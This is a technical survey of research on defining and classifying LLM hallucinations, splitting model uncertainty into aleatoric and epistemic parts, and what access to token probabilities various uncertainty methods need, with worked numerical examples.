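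"Context-conflicting" and "context inconsistency" apply to different rows in the table of outputs because Zhang and colleagues use *context* to mean the model's own earlier output, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean the user's text. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) adds a third meaning with *context errors*, which are statements that are true but misleading where they appear. In one basketball report, the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts" comes just after a sentence about the Grizzlies' leading scorer. Thomas did score 15 points, but he was playing for the other team.

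The word "context" can easily mislead a reader of statistics. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, applied Zhang and colleagues' categories to 800 real exchanges with chatbots. Of the 251 responses that contained a hallucination, 157 were fact-conflicting, 85 input-conflicting and only 9 context-conflicting. Misreadings of a user's text are among the 85 input-conflicting cases, but a reader who took "context" in Huang and colleagues' sense might look at the 9 and conclude that models almost never make them.

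One of the study's input-conflicting examples may not count as instruction inconsistency under Huang and colleagues' scheme. A user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead. That category covers only unintentional departures from *non-malicious* instructions, and Huang and colleagues note that some departures serve safety guidelines.

### Does the output follow from the source?

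A very simple task exposes gaps in the definitions, as van Deemter showed in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). A system receives a database record for an Italian restaurant with low prices and has to put it into words. Two questions then sort the possible outputs:

| Output | Does it follow from the record? | Does the record follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An affordable Italian restaurant" | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
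| "An Italian restaurant" | Yes | No | Too weak |
| "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | No | Yes | Too strong |
| "A veggie restaurant" | No | No | Independent of the record |
| "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" | No | No | Contradicts the record |

Ji and colleagues' scheme has no label for the output that is too weak. It labels both "veggie" outputs extrinsic, although only one of them leaves out the price and the cuisine. Dušek and Kasner's scheme has a label for omissions, but it gives the independent output and the contradictory one the same two labels, hallucination and omission. Van Deemter objects that each scheme groups together errors that carry different risks in real life.

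There is a good case for the older labels. A summary has to leave things out, so an omission is often not an error, and van Deemter accepts that the analysis applies in full only when the output should express everything in the input. Grouping the two "veggie" outputs also makes sense for a person checking them, because in both cases the record doesn't show whether the restaurant is vegetarian.

The logical analysis is harder to apply to a question without a source, because there is no clear input for the answer to follow from. Van Deemter considers treating all the data that determine the response as the input. Those data contain contradictions, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so no output could count as a hallucination unless the analysis used a different logic.

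### Should the reference be the training data or the world?

*HalluLens* uses the training data as a reference and avoids the logical problem by accepting any output that some part of the data supports. It argues that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which may be hard to choose and controversial. It defines hallucination as a failure to stay consistent with what the model had access to, in training or in the input. It criticises Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues for merging hallucination with factuality.

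*HalluLens* gives two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. This answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris Games, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. In the second, a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place *according to the document*. The answer "Paris" is true, but *HalluLens* counts it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

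By the same reasoning, giving the old count of women laureates is not a hallucination, and neither is repeating that Curie came from Kraków, but correcting Kraków to Warsaw is. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when it is uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no facts, while retrieving documents can supply facts the model lacks.

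The best defense of the older surveys is that users need true answers. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which a model may learn from misinformation repeated many times in its training data. They call the result an *imitative falsehood* and treat it as a hallucination. *HalluLens* would not classify it as one, even though it misleads the user just as much.

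It is also difficult to check a model's answers against its training data. *HalluLens* builds its questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Its tests of factual answers are therefore closer to an ordinary factuality test than the definition suggests.

Liu and colleagues' *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* lets evaluators choose the reference but requires them to state it. An evaluator specifies a *reference world*, which determines what is true; a *view*, the part of that world available to the model; and a *conflict policy*, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if any claim is false. For Curie's birthplace, the conflict policy determines whether "Warsaw" or "Kraków" is the hallucination.

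The definition handles unsupported additions less well. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a retrieved document describes a fictional country without giving its population, and the model invents a figure. They mark the claim as unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination on its own. The Becquerel statement would also be unknown if the passage were the reference. The definition covers Ji and colleagues' extrinsic category only if the evaluator adds a rule that anything missing from the passage is false.

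Liu and colleagues also exclude some errors that Huang and colleagues count as hallucinations. If an agent has correct beliefs about its environment but ignores its goal, Liu and colleagues call this a failure to follow instructions, not a hallucination. They also exclude confident guesses, where a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. Yet their formal definition depends only on whether the output makes a false claim, so it does not distinguish a guess from a mistaken belief.

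They consider the objection that a single definition adds little because summarisation, question answering and agents already have their own measures and remedies. They reply that a common structure helps to predict which remedies will work. Retrieval, for example, greatly reduces errors about facts in documents but barely helps when the relevant truth is the state of a running program. This is a good reason to state the reference, but it does not require researchers to abandon the existing labels. "Context inconsistency", in Huang and colleagues' sense, already means that the supplied text was the reference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of conflict policy can also remain subjective.

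### Must a hallucination be confident?

In 2024, Venkit and colleagues published an audit of how language researchers use the term "hallucination". Citing this audit, Liu and colleagues say that fields such as translation and summarisation stress different aspects of hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that earlier research also found that the proportion of papers defining the term has declined steadily since 2021 and that about 40% of researchers prefer "fabrication".

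*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* includes an audit of papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 23% treated hallucination detection and uncertainty estimation as separate tasks. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that researchers often conflate the two even when they think they shouldn't.

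The paper proposes a test that repeats the same question with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, but no hints. Suppose a model answers that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1921. If any variant produces the correct year, 1911, the error is a *semantic illusion*, because the model can reach the right answer. If every variant produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*. If no variant produces the right answer but at least one leads the model to express uncertainty, the label is *expressed uncertainty*, which the paper does not count as hallucination.

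Under this last rule, a wrong answer such as "1921" does not count as a hallucination if the model says "I don't know" when the question is rephrased. The rule applies even if the model first answered with complete confidence and a user who asked only once saw no sign of doubt.

Defenders of the older schemes can also point out that their labels need only the output and a reference, while this test requires access to the model and many further answers. The test's labels also depend on which variants are used. According to the paper, adding variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The test is most useful to developers, who can easily repeat questions and want to know whether a better prompt might fix an error.

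Reiter argues that a yes-or-no label also ignores how much harm an error does. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong care. The same mistake about the patient's wife probably matters less. A system with more hallucinations may therefore be preferable if fewer of them are serious.

Existing schemes can record severity separately, but Reiter's other proposal would change the definition itself. It would count any statement that leads readers to believe something false, even if the statement is literally true, so it would cover the sentence about Isaiah Thomas. However, the label would then depend on what readers infer, which varies from reader to reader.

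### Can people and detectors apply the categories?

Even deciding whether a response contains a hallucination is difficult. In Ren and colleagues' study, three trained annotators independently judged the same 200 two-exchange dialogues. Their agreement on whether a hallucination was present had a *Fleiss's kappa* of 0.591, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure does not measure whether they agreed on the category. One annotator labelled the other 200 dialogues alone, so the counts for each category depend partly on one person's judgement.

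Some disagreements come from ordinary language, and better annotator training would not remove them. Reiter reports that readers disagreed about a claim that a basketball team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, because some took the word to mean two players and others three. Praise is also hard to label. It can be an overclaim under Huang and colleagues' scheme, but in a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues encourage annotators to ignore phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove them false in court.

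Ren and colleagues also asked six language models to sort the hallucinated responses into Zhang and colleagues' three categories. They measured performance by *F1*, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The best score, averaged over the categories in proportion to their size, was 69.92 out of 100, and the worst was 17.04. A program that always answered "fact-conflicting" would score about 48, higher than two of the six models did. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, identified none of the nine context-conflicting cases. Much stronger models are now available, but nine examples are too few to measure reliably how well they identify that category.

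Specialised training produces better figures. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expands Huang and colleagues' two main groups into 11 categories. It adds information omission, which addresses one of van Deemter's complaints, and separates contradictions of the input from unsupported additions to it. The labels that apply depend on the task. For example, an unsupported addition is an error in a summary but not in an answer to a request for new information.

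To create training data, the researchers had GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen type into correct outputs, which produced about 90,000 examples. For the test set, two annotators checked whether each inserted error fitted its intended type and met further criteria, and they agreed on 80.56% of the examples. This was easier than choosing among 11 categories, because the annotators already knew which label to consider. After the researchers removed or edited unsuitable examples, the test set contained 1,124 outputs with errors and 1,124 without.

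The 14-billion-parameter detector correctly classified whether an output contained a hallucination in 89.10% of cases, but its accuracy was 83.05% when it also had to give the exact type. The difference of about 6 percentage points comes entirely from the half of the test set that contains errors, so the detector detected a hallucination but mislabeled its type in about 12% of those outputs.

The detector did worse on factual errors than its overall accuracy suggests. Its F1 score was 35.90 for *factual recall errors*, where a single fact is wrong, and 26.87 for *factual inference errors*, such as confusing two people or two periods. It often classified these outputs as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge. It also confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output. Since GPT-4o inserted each error to fit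 one category, the test provides little evidence about outputs that fit several, such as the wrong year in Curie's summary.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* avoids some of these difficulties by basing its labels on repeated answers instead of a reader's choice of category. Labels from about ten paraphrases of each question agreed closely with those from the full set of 30 (kappa of about 0.8). The labels were also fairly stable when the decoding settings changed. For Llama models, the wording of the answers was identical only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time. Each label applies to one model's behaviour on one question, so researchers have to repeat the labelling for each new model.

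## Do surveys agree on where a model's uncertainty comes from?

Most surveys start by dividing uncertainty into *aleatoric*, which comes from randomness or ambiguity, and *epistemic*, which comes from missing knowledge. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

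According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" first described views of probability. In the aleatoric view, a probability is the stable frequency of an event, and in the epistemic view it is a degree of belief. Researchers later applied the words to models and proposed that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

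### Splitting uncertainty in two

The usual formula imagines many versions of a model, each with different parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Some versions fit the training data better than others and so count as more plausible. Kang and colleagues give the formula for a question x and an answer y, which in simplified notation is:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the versions' average prediction, with more weight for the more plausible versions. The first term on the right is the average of the versions' entropies. It counts as aleatoric because it would remain even if someone knew the right parameters. The last term is the *mutual information* between the answer and the parameters, which measures how much the versions disagree and counts as epistemic.

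Suppose two equally plausible versions of a model answer a yes/no question. The table gives entropies in nats, which use the natural logarithm (0.693 nats equal 1 bit).

| Probability of "yes" in each version | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When both versions of the model give "yes" a probability of 0.5, they agree that either answer is equally likely. When one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, each prediction is nearly certain but the two contradict each other, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is the same. When both versions give 0.99, the epistemic term is zero even if the correct answer is "no", because mutual information measures disagreement and cannot reveal a mistake that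 every version shares.

Kang and colleagues also present a decomposition that compares the prediction with the truth. Its aleatoric part is the error that even a perfect model would make, and its epistemic part is the actual model's additional error. This decomposition can contradict the first formula. For example, two versions of a model can assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to a fair coin landing heads. Their average of 0.5 is exactly right, so the additional error is zero, but the mutual information in the first formula is 0.637 nats.

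Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and argue that their principles conflict. In one example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would call it maximal. Those who define it by the number of plausible models would call it almost minimal, because only two remain. A third group would judge it by how much of the training data resembles the question.

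Researchers also disagree about the definition of aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error, no matter how much data is used. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can avoid it, while others call it reducible because a curve would fit better.

### Why the split is hard to apply to language models

The first formula needs a distribution over parameters. Liang and colleagues point out that large language models have too many parameters to approximate this distribution well, and that the parameters are often inaccessible. Developers usually offer a single trained model rather than many versions weighted by plausibility. Researchers can train several small add-ons to one model or compare unrelated models, but both methods are rough substitutes for the distribution.

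Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the setting, meaning the possible inputs and outputs, the models under consideration and the distribution of the data. Two groups of objects may overlap when a learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. The second measurement lets the learner resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible with only one. It can also add epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

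Whether a language model's uncertainty is classed as aleatoric depends on how its inputs and outputs are defined. Shorinwa and colleagues use the question "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" as an example of purely aleatoric uncertainty, but much of that uncertainty disappears if the system can look up a weather forecast, which changes its input. If a model alternates between "Dulce" and "Dulce of Barcelona", the variation counts as aleatoric uncertainty when an output is defined as an exact string of text, but not when it is defined as a meaning, because both strings give the same answer.

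Conversation makes it even harder to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty seems aleatoric because the chatbot cannot resolve it from the question alone, but it also seems epistemic because the chatbot can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an argument from engineering that the choice of label is subjective and serves only to communicate which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

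In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may also fail to separate the two. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues that found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between aleatoric and epistemic estimates across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, a task for which researchers usually use epistemic estimates. The result that Kirchhof and colleagues reproduce comes from image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

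### Four replacements

Several works propose finer schemes for language models. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty and calibration, distinguish input, reasoning, parameter and prediction uncertainty. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies uncertainty by stage of the model's life cycle. Kirchhof and colleagues focus on conversations with users, and Ou and colleagues focus on the steps that produce an answer. The table gives the closest category in each scheme.

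| What makes the answer uncertain | Liu and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues | Kirchhof and colleagues | Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question is unclear or incomplete | Input | Operational: inference | Underspecification | Input |
| The model has gaps or errors in its knowledge | Parameter | Operational: training or alignment | None | Parameter |
| Several next tokens have similar probabilities | Prediction | Operational: inference | None | Token-level |
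| Sampling picks tokens at random | Prediction | Operational: inference | None | Decoding |
| Different lines of reasoning reach different conclusions | Reasoning | Operational: inference | None | Derived from the other four |
| The reader cannot tell how far to trust the text | None | Output | Output | None |

Liu and colleagues use the classical terms, calling input uncertainty aleatoric and parameter uncertainty epistemic, and say that reasoning and prediction uncertainty can be either or both. Their separate category for reasoning is useful when a model works through many steps or retrieves documents, because each step can introduce uncertainty. Prediction uncertainty is less useful as a source because it refers to variation among sampled answers, which can itself result from an unclear question or a gap in knowledge. Of the 35 entries in the survey's overview of methods, 21 have prediction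 uncertainty as their only label, so for most methods the scheme does little to identify where the uncertainty comes from.

Beigi and colleagues also trace uncertainty to how the model was developed. The sources of this *operational* uncertainty include training data, model design and alignment. In the training data, they list ambiguous words, changing language, errors, poor coverage, outdated or contaminated content and human biases. During alignment, people who rate answers may disagree or interpret the guidelines differently. The scheme resembles Huang and colleagues' causes of hallucination, which also cover data, training and inference. However, some of the sources Beigi and colleagues list can cause mistakes without making the model uncertain. A model trained on biased text may give the same biased answer every time with high probability, so a score that measures the spread of answers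 would miss the bias.

Kirchhof and colleagues offer three directions for research, not a full list of sources. *Underspecification* covers missing context, as in the Harry Potter question, and also an unclear task. If a user pastes in a paragraph without any instruction, the model has to allow for a summary, a translation and other tasks t:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt

More training cannot remove this uncertainty, because only the user knows what they want. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. Their other two directions concern what to do about uncertainty. In *interactive learning*, the model asks follow-up questions. With *output uncertainties*, it tells the user which answers remain possible, why, and what would decide between them.

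Ou and colleagues describe how a model produces an answer with the formula y = f(P(x, θ)), where P gives the token probabilities and f is the decoding procedure. Their four sources of uncertainty are the parts of this formula. They treat reasoning uncertainty as a result of the other sources, because differences in tokens and decoding accumulate over successive steps. The scheme suits experiments because a researcher can rephrase the question or change the decoding rule while keeping everything else the same.

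The token distribution, though, is determined by the input and parameters, apart from small numerical differences between runs. It shows uncertainty from those two sources more than it adds a new one. Decoding is a separate source of variation in the output, but it doesn't change the model's underlying uncertainty. If a model gives Urraca and Dulce almost equal probability, greedy decoding will produce the same name every time, even though the two names remain almost equally probable.

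An unclear question is the only source of uncertainty that all four schemes name. Liu et al., Beigi et al. and Ou et al. also include gaps in the model's knowledge. Kirchhof et al. discuss such gaps but leave them outside their three categories. Beigi et al. use the word "output" for the difficulty of judging a text, as when a doctor receives several possible diagnoses with no supporting evidence, while Kirchhof et al. use it for the way a model communicates its remaining uncertainty.

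### The case for keeping the classical pair

Kang and colleagues still use the categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, mainly because of the link with hallucination, since a model that has to answer without enough knowledge is more likely to make something up. Shorinwa and colleagues also use both categories. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini was asked for the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 and answered 6 instead of 5. They call this uncertainty epistemic because further training could remove it.

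Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that the distinction between sources of uncertainty may not matter if a system must answer immediately. It matters when the system can decline, wait or gather information, because the choice then depends on whether more information would help. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful in training, especially in *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. They also note that in 2024 about one new preprint a day used the terms in its title or abstract. They ask researchers who use the terms to define them and say what the estimates are for.

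The pair and its replacements also classify uncertainty along different axes. "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe whether more information would reduce the uncertainty, while "input" and "parameter" describe where it entered. A single case can have a label on each axis, as in Liu and colleagues' scheme. The complaint that two categories are too coarse is therefore a reason to add an axis, but not necessarily to drop the old one. The finer categories are useful if uncertainty from different sources behaves differently when researchers measure it.

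### Can existing scores tell the sources apart?

In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested whether common uncertainty scores still reveal gaps in knowledge when a question has several correct answers. They took two existing sets of questions and added a "true" probability for each answer, creating MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. They based the probabilities on how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. For the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

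They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the distance between these probabilities and its own, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. They then checked how well each score ranked questions by this distance. Random ranking would give a result of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The table shows the lowest and highest results across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For the ensemble, which combines three models, it shows the results for the two versions tested. TriviaQA is a set of questions with one correct answer each.

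| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small neural network trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every score did much worse on the questions with several answers. The ensemble fell furthest on MAQA\*, from the most consistent results in the table to chance, even though it uses mutual information, the classical measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some scores ranked questions in the wrong order when the true answers were most evenly spread.

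Tomov and colleagues explain why the scores work when there is only one correct answer. The epistemic uncertainty is then −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If the model spreads its probability so widely that no answer gets more than 0.4, then p is at most 0.4 and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.92 nats. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high when entropy is low, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer, but this should be uncommon if the model is accurate on average.

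The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a model gives Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. If those are the true probabilities, the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero. If Anna were the only correct answer, its epistemic uncertainty would be −ln 0.33, or about 1.1 nats. The model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers. They also show that mutual information can be high when epistemic uncertainty is zero. Their evidence against scores from hidden states comes only from the experiment.

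The definition of truth is the weakest part of the study. A model that always says "Elsa" is always correct, but it has high epistemic uncertainty by this measure because it gives Anna too little probability. Few users would call that a gap in knowledge. Tomov and colleagues found similar probabilities in another large collection of text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies given unlimited data.

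Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this difficulty by accepting any valid answer as correct. They also separate questions with several answers from unclear questions. They used GPT-5 to write three versions of each existing question: one with a single answer, one with several, and one that lacks the information needed to answer it. People then checked these versions. One question with several answers is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." An invented single-answer version is "Which faction fought for Charles I in the English Civil War?", and an invented version that lacks information is "Which faction fought for him in the war?" The final set has 539 questions of each type.

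The researchers tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. For each method, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 0 means the method did as well as discarding answers at random, and 1 means it discarded them in the best possible order. When a question was unclear, a model's response counted as correct only if it asked for clarification. The table shows scores for five of the methods, averaged across the five models.

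| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of different meanings in repeated answers | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density, which combines probabilities with similarity of meaning | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
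| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse when the questions included another source of uncertainty. Semantic density and stated confidence did best on questions with one answer, but their performance dropped the most on questions with several. How well stated confidence worked also varied greatly between models. On questions with several answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but did far worse for Llama-3.3-70B.

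The two added sources pushed uncertainty scores in opposite directions. When a question had several valid answers, the scores for correct responses were too high. If a model divides its probability equally among N good answers, each has a probability of 1/N, and the score rises to ln N even though the model can produce all of them. Unclear questions made the scores too low. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. Their answers consistently followed one interpretation, so the scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

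The best evidence for a finer scheme is that several valid answers and an ambiguous meaning, which Kang and colleagues both count as aleatoric, distort scores in opposite ways and call for different responses. A model needs clarification when a question is unclear, but it can give any one of the answers when several are good. The experiment does not support every new category, because it did not vary decoding or reasoning as separate sources and left out models trained to reason at length. None of the four replacement schemes has a main category for questions with several correct answers, even though these lowered most methods' results more than unclear questions did.

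Papers also use "ambiguity" for different things. Tomov and colleagues use it for questions with several correct answers and set aside questions that clearer wording would resolve. Goloburda and colleagues use it for unclear questions and call the existence of several correct answers *output variability*.

A method needs more than one distribution of answers to separate the sources of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe one that generates several clarifications of a question, answers each and uses mutual information to measure how much the answers disagree. For "Who was King Afonso's mother?", the clarifications might specify Afonso I, Afonso II and Afonso III. If the model answers consistently for each king but names different women, the original question was unclear. If its answers still vary for each king, it probably lacks the knowledge. This reverses the classical labels, which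 treat disagreement between versions of a model as epistemic. Here the disagreement is between versions of a question, and it indicates input uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues class as aleatoric. The method does not help with the question about the princesses in *Frozen*, which is already clear but has two correct answers.

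## What does white-box access mean, and what can be measured with it?

The uncertainty methods a person can use depend on what information they can get from the model. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can record every hidden state and attention weight, while a customer of a commercial service may receive only text. Some surveys of uncertainty therefore sort methods by *access*, but they divide the levels differently.

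### Two levels or three

*LM-Polygraph* and the later benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues use two levels of access. They classify a method as white-box if it needs the *logits* (the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities), the outputs of internal layers, or the model itself.

Kang and colleagues divide methods into three levels of access. Their white-box level covers only methods that read hidden states, attention weights or parameters, which requires running the model locally. They put methods that read token probabilities or logits in a *grey-box* level between white-box and black-box.

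Adding a grey-box level greatly reduces the number of methods classed as white-box. Vashurin and colleagues list 19 white-box methods, but 15 of them use token probabilities and would be grey-box by Kang and colleagues' definitions. Only the other four need the model's internal layers. Kang and colleagues' own table has 11 black-box, 11 grey-box and 13 white-box methods.

Two levels of access are enough for a benchmark, because researchers who run open models have access to everything anyway. Three are more useful to a developer choosing a method for a commercial service. The grey-box level is loosely defined, though. Kang and colleagues also include partial embeddings and other information that a provider chooses to release, so two grey-box services can support different methods. If a service returns only the probability of each generated token, a developer can calculate the probability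 of the whole answer, but measuring how the model spread its probability over other possible tokens requires their probabilities too.

### What commercial services return

As of late 2026, several leading commercial models no longer return token probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token, but support for such options varies between models, particularly among newer ones that reason before they answer.

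According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use the log-probability options in their requests only if they set the model's *reasoning effort* to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models the guide presents as the most capable, do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so a developer who wants token probabilities from them has to turn reasoning off.

Some models have given users only limited access to token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All of them could return the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed on all except GPT-5.1. A later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still produced an error.

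Google added token probabilities to Gemini's output and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for these probabilities had stopped working on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, had the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, but not with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply on Google's forum described the change as deliberate and said that log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". This reply covers only the Gemini 3 series and is weaker evidence than official documentation.

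Users of these models cannot use grey-box methods. They can use a black-box method or switch to an open model, which also gives them white-box access. Some published grey-box results will also become impossible to repeat. Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini in their experiments, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

### How LM-Polygraph's categories changed

LM-Polygraph also classifies methods by the idea behind them. These categories changed between the 2023 paper, which lists 19 methods, and the 2025 benchmark, which lists 29.

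| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box categories | Information-based, meaning diversity, ensembling, density-based, reflexive | Information-based, sample diversity, density-based, reflexive |
| Black-box categories | Meaning diversity | Sample diversity, information-based, reflexive |
| Category of Monte Carlo sequence entropy | Information-based | Sample diversity |

*Information-based* methods use token probabilities, and *density-based* methods measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data. *Monte Carlo sequence entropy* samples several answers and averages their negative log-probabilities. It has been placed in two categories and fits both, because it uses probabilities and draws samples. The method did not change when it was reclassified, and it still requires a lot of computation.

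The new name, "sample diversity", suits Monte Carlo sequence entropy better than "meaning diversity" would have, because the method treats "Dulce" and "Dulce of Barcelona" as different answers. The old name already fit *lexical similarity* poorly, since that method compares the words of sampled answers. Semantic entropy was also hard to place. The 2023 table puts it under meaning diversity, but the paper's text mentions it among the information-based methods.

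*Ensembling* compares several versions of a model with different parameters, for example from separate training runs. Vashurin and colleagues do not explain why they left it out of their table, but they describe it as a very strong baseline for classification that requires running the model repeatedly and storing several sets of parameters. These compute and storage requirements are a likely reason for the omission. Research on the idea has continued, and the survey by Liang and colleagues covers several methods that vary a model's parameters, including TokUR, from 2026.

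The only reflexive method in the 2023 table was the white-box P(True). The 2025 table adds a black-box version of it and two methods that ask the model to state its confidence. It also lists one information-based method, LabelProb, as black-box. Three of the four categories now appear at both access levels, compared with one of five in 2023, so it is harder to infer the access a method needs from its category. Density-based methods are the exception because they always need hidden states.

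The 2025 table also adds a column showing whether a method can score single claims or only a whole answer. This matters for long answers, which may mix true and false claims. Vashurin and colleagues explain that sampling-based methods cannot score individual claims, because another sample may leave a claim out. Sequence probability can score a claim by multiplying the probabilities of only that claim's tokens.

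### Scores from token probabilities

Suppose a model is asked who Afonso II's mother was and answers "Dulce of Barcelona". In this simplified example, each word is one token, and the three tokens have invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8.

The *sequence probability* is the product, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Vashurin and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get an uncertainty score, which is 0.64 here. Kang and colleagues use the logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

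ln 0.9 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223 ≈ −1.02

*Length normalisation* divides this sum by the number of tokens, L. The mean log-probability is −1.02 / 3 ≈ −0.34. *Perplexity* puts the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p(y_l | x, y₁, …, y_l₋₁))

The perplexity here is exp(0.34) ≈ 1.41. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity ranks answers in the reverse order of mean log-probability, because higher perplexity means higher uncertainty.

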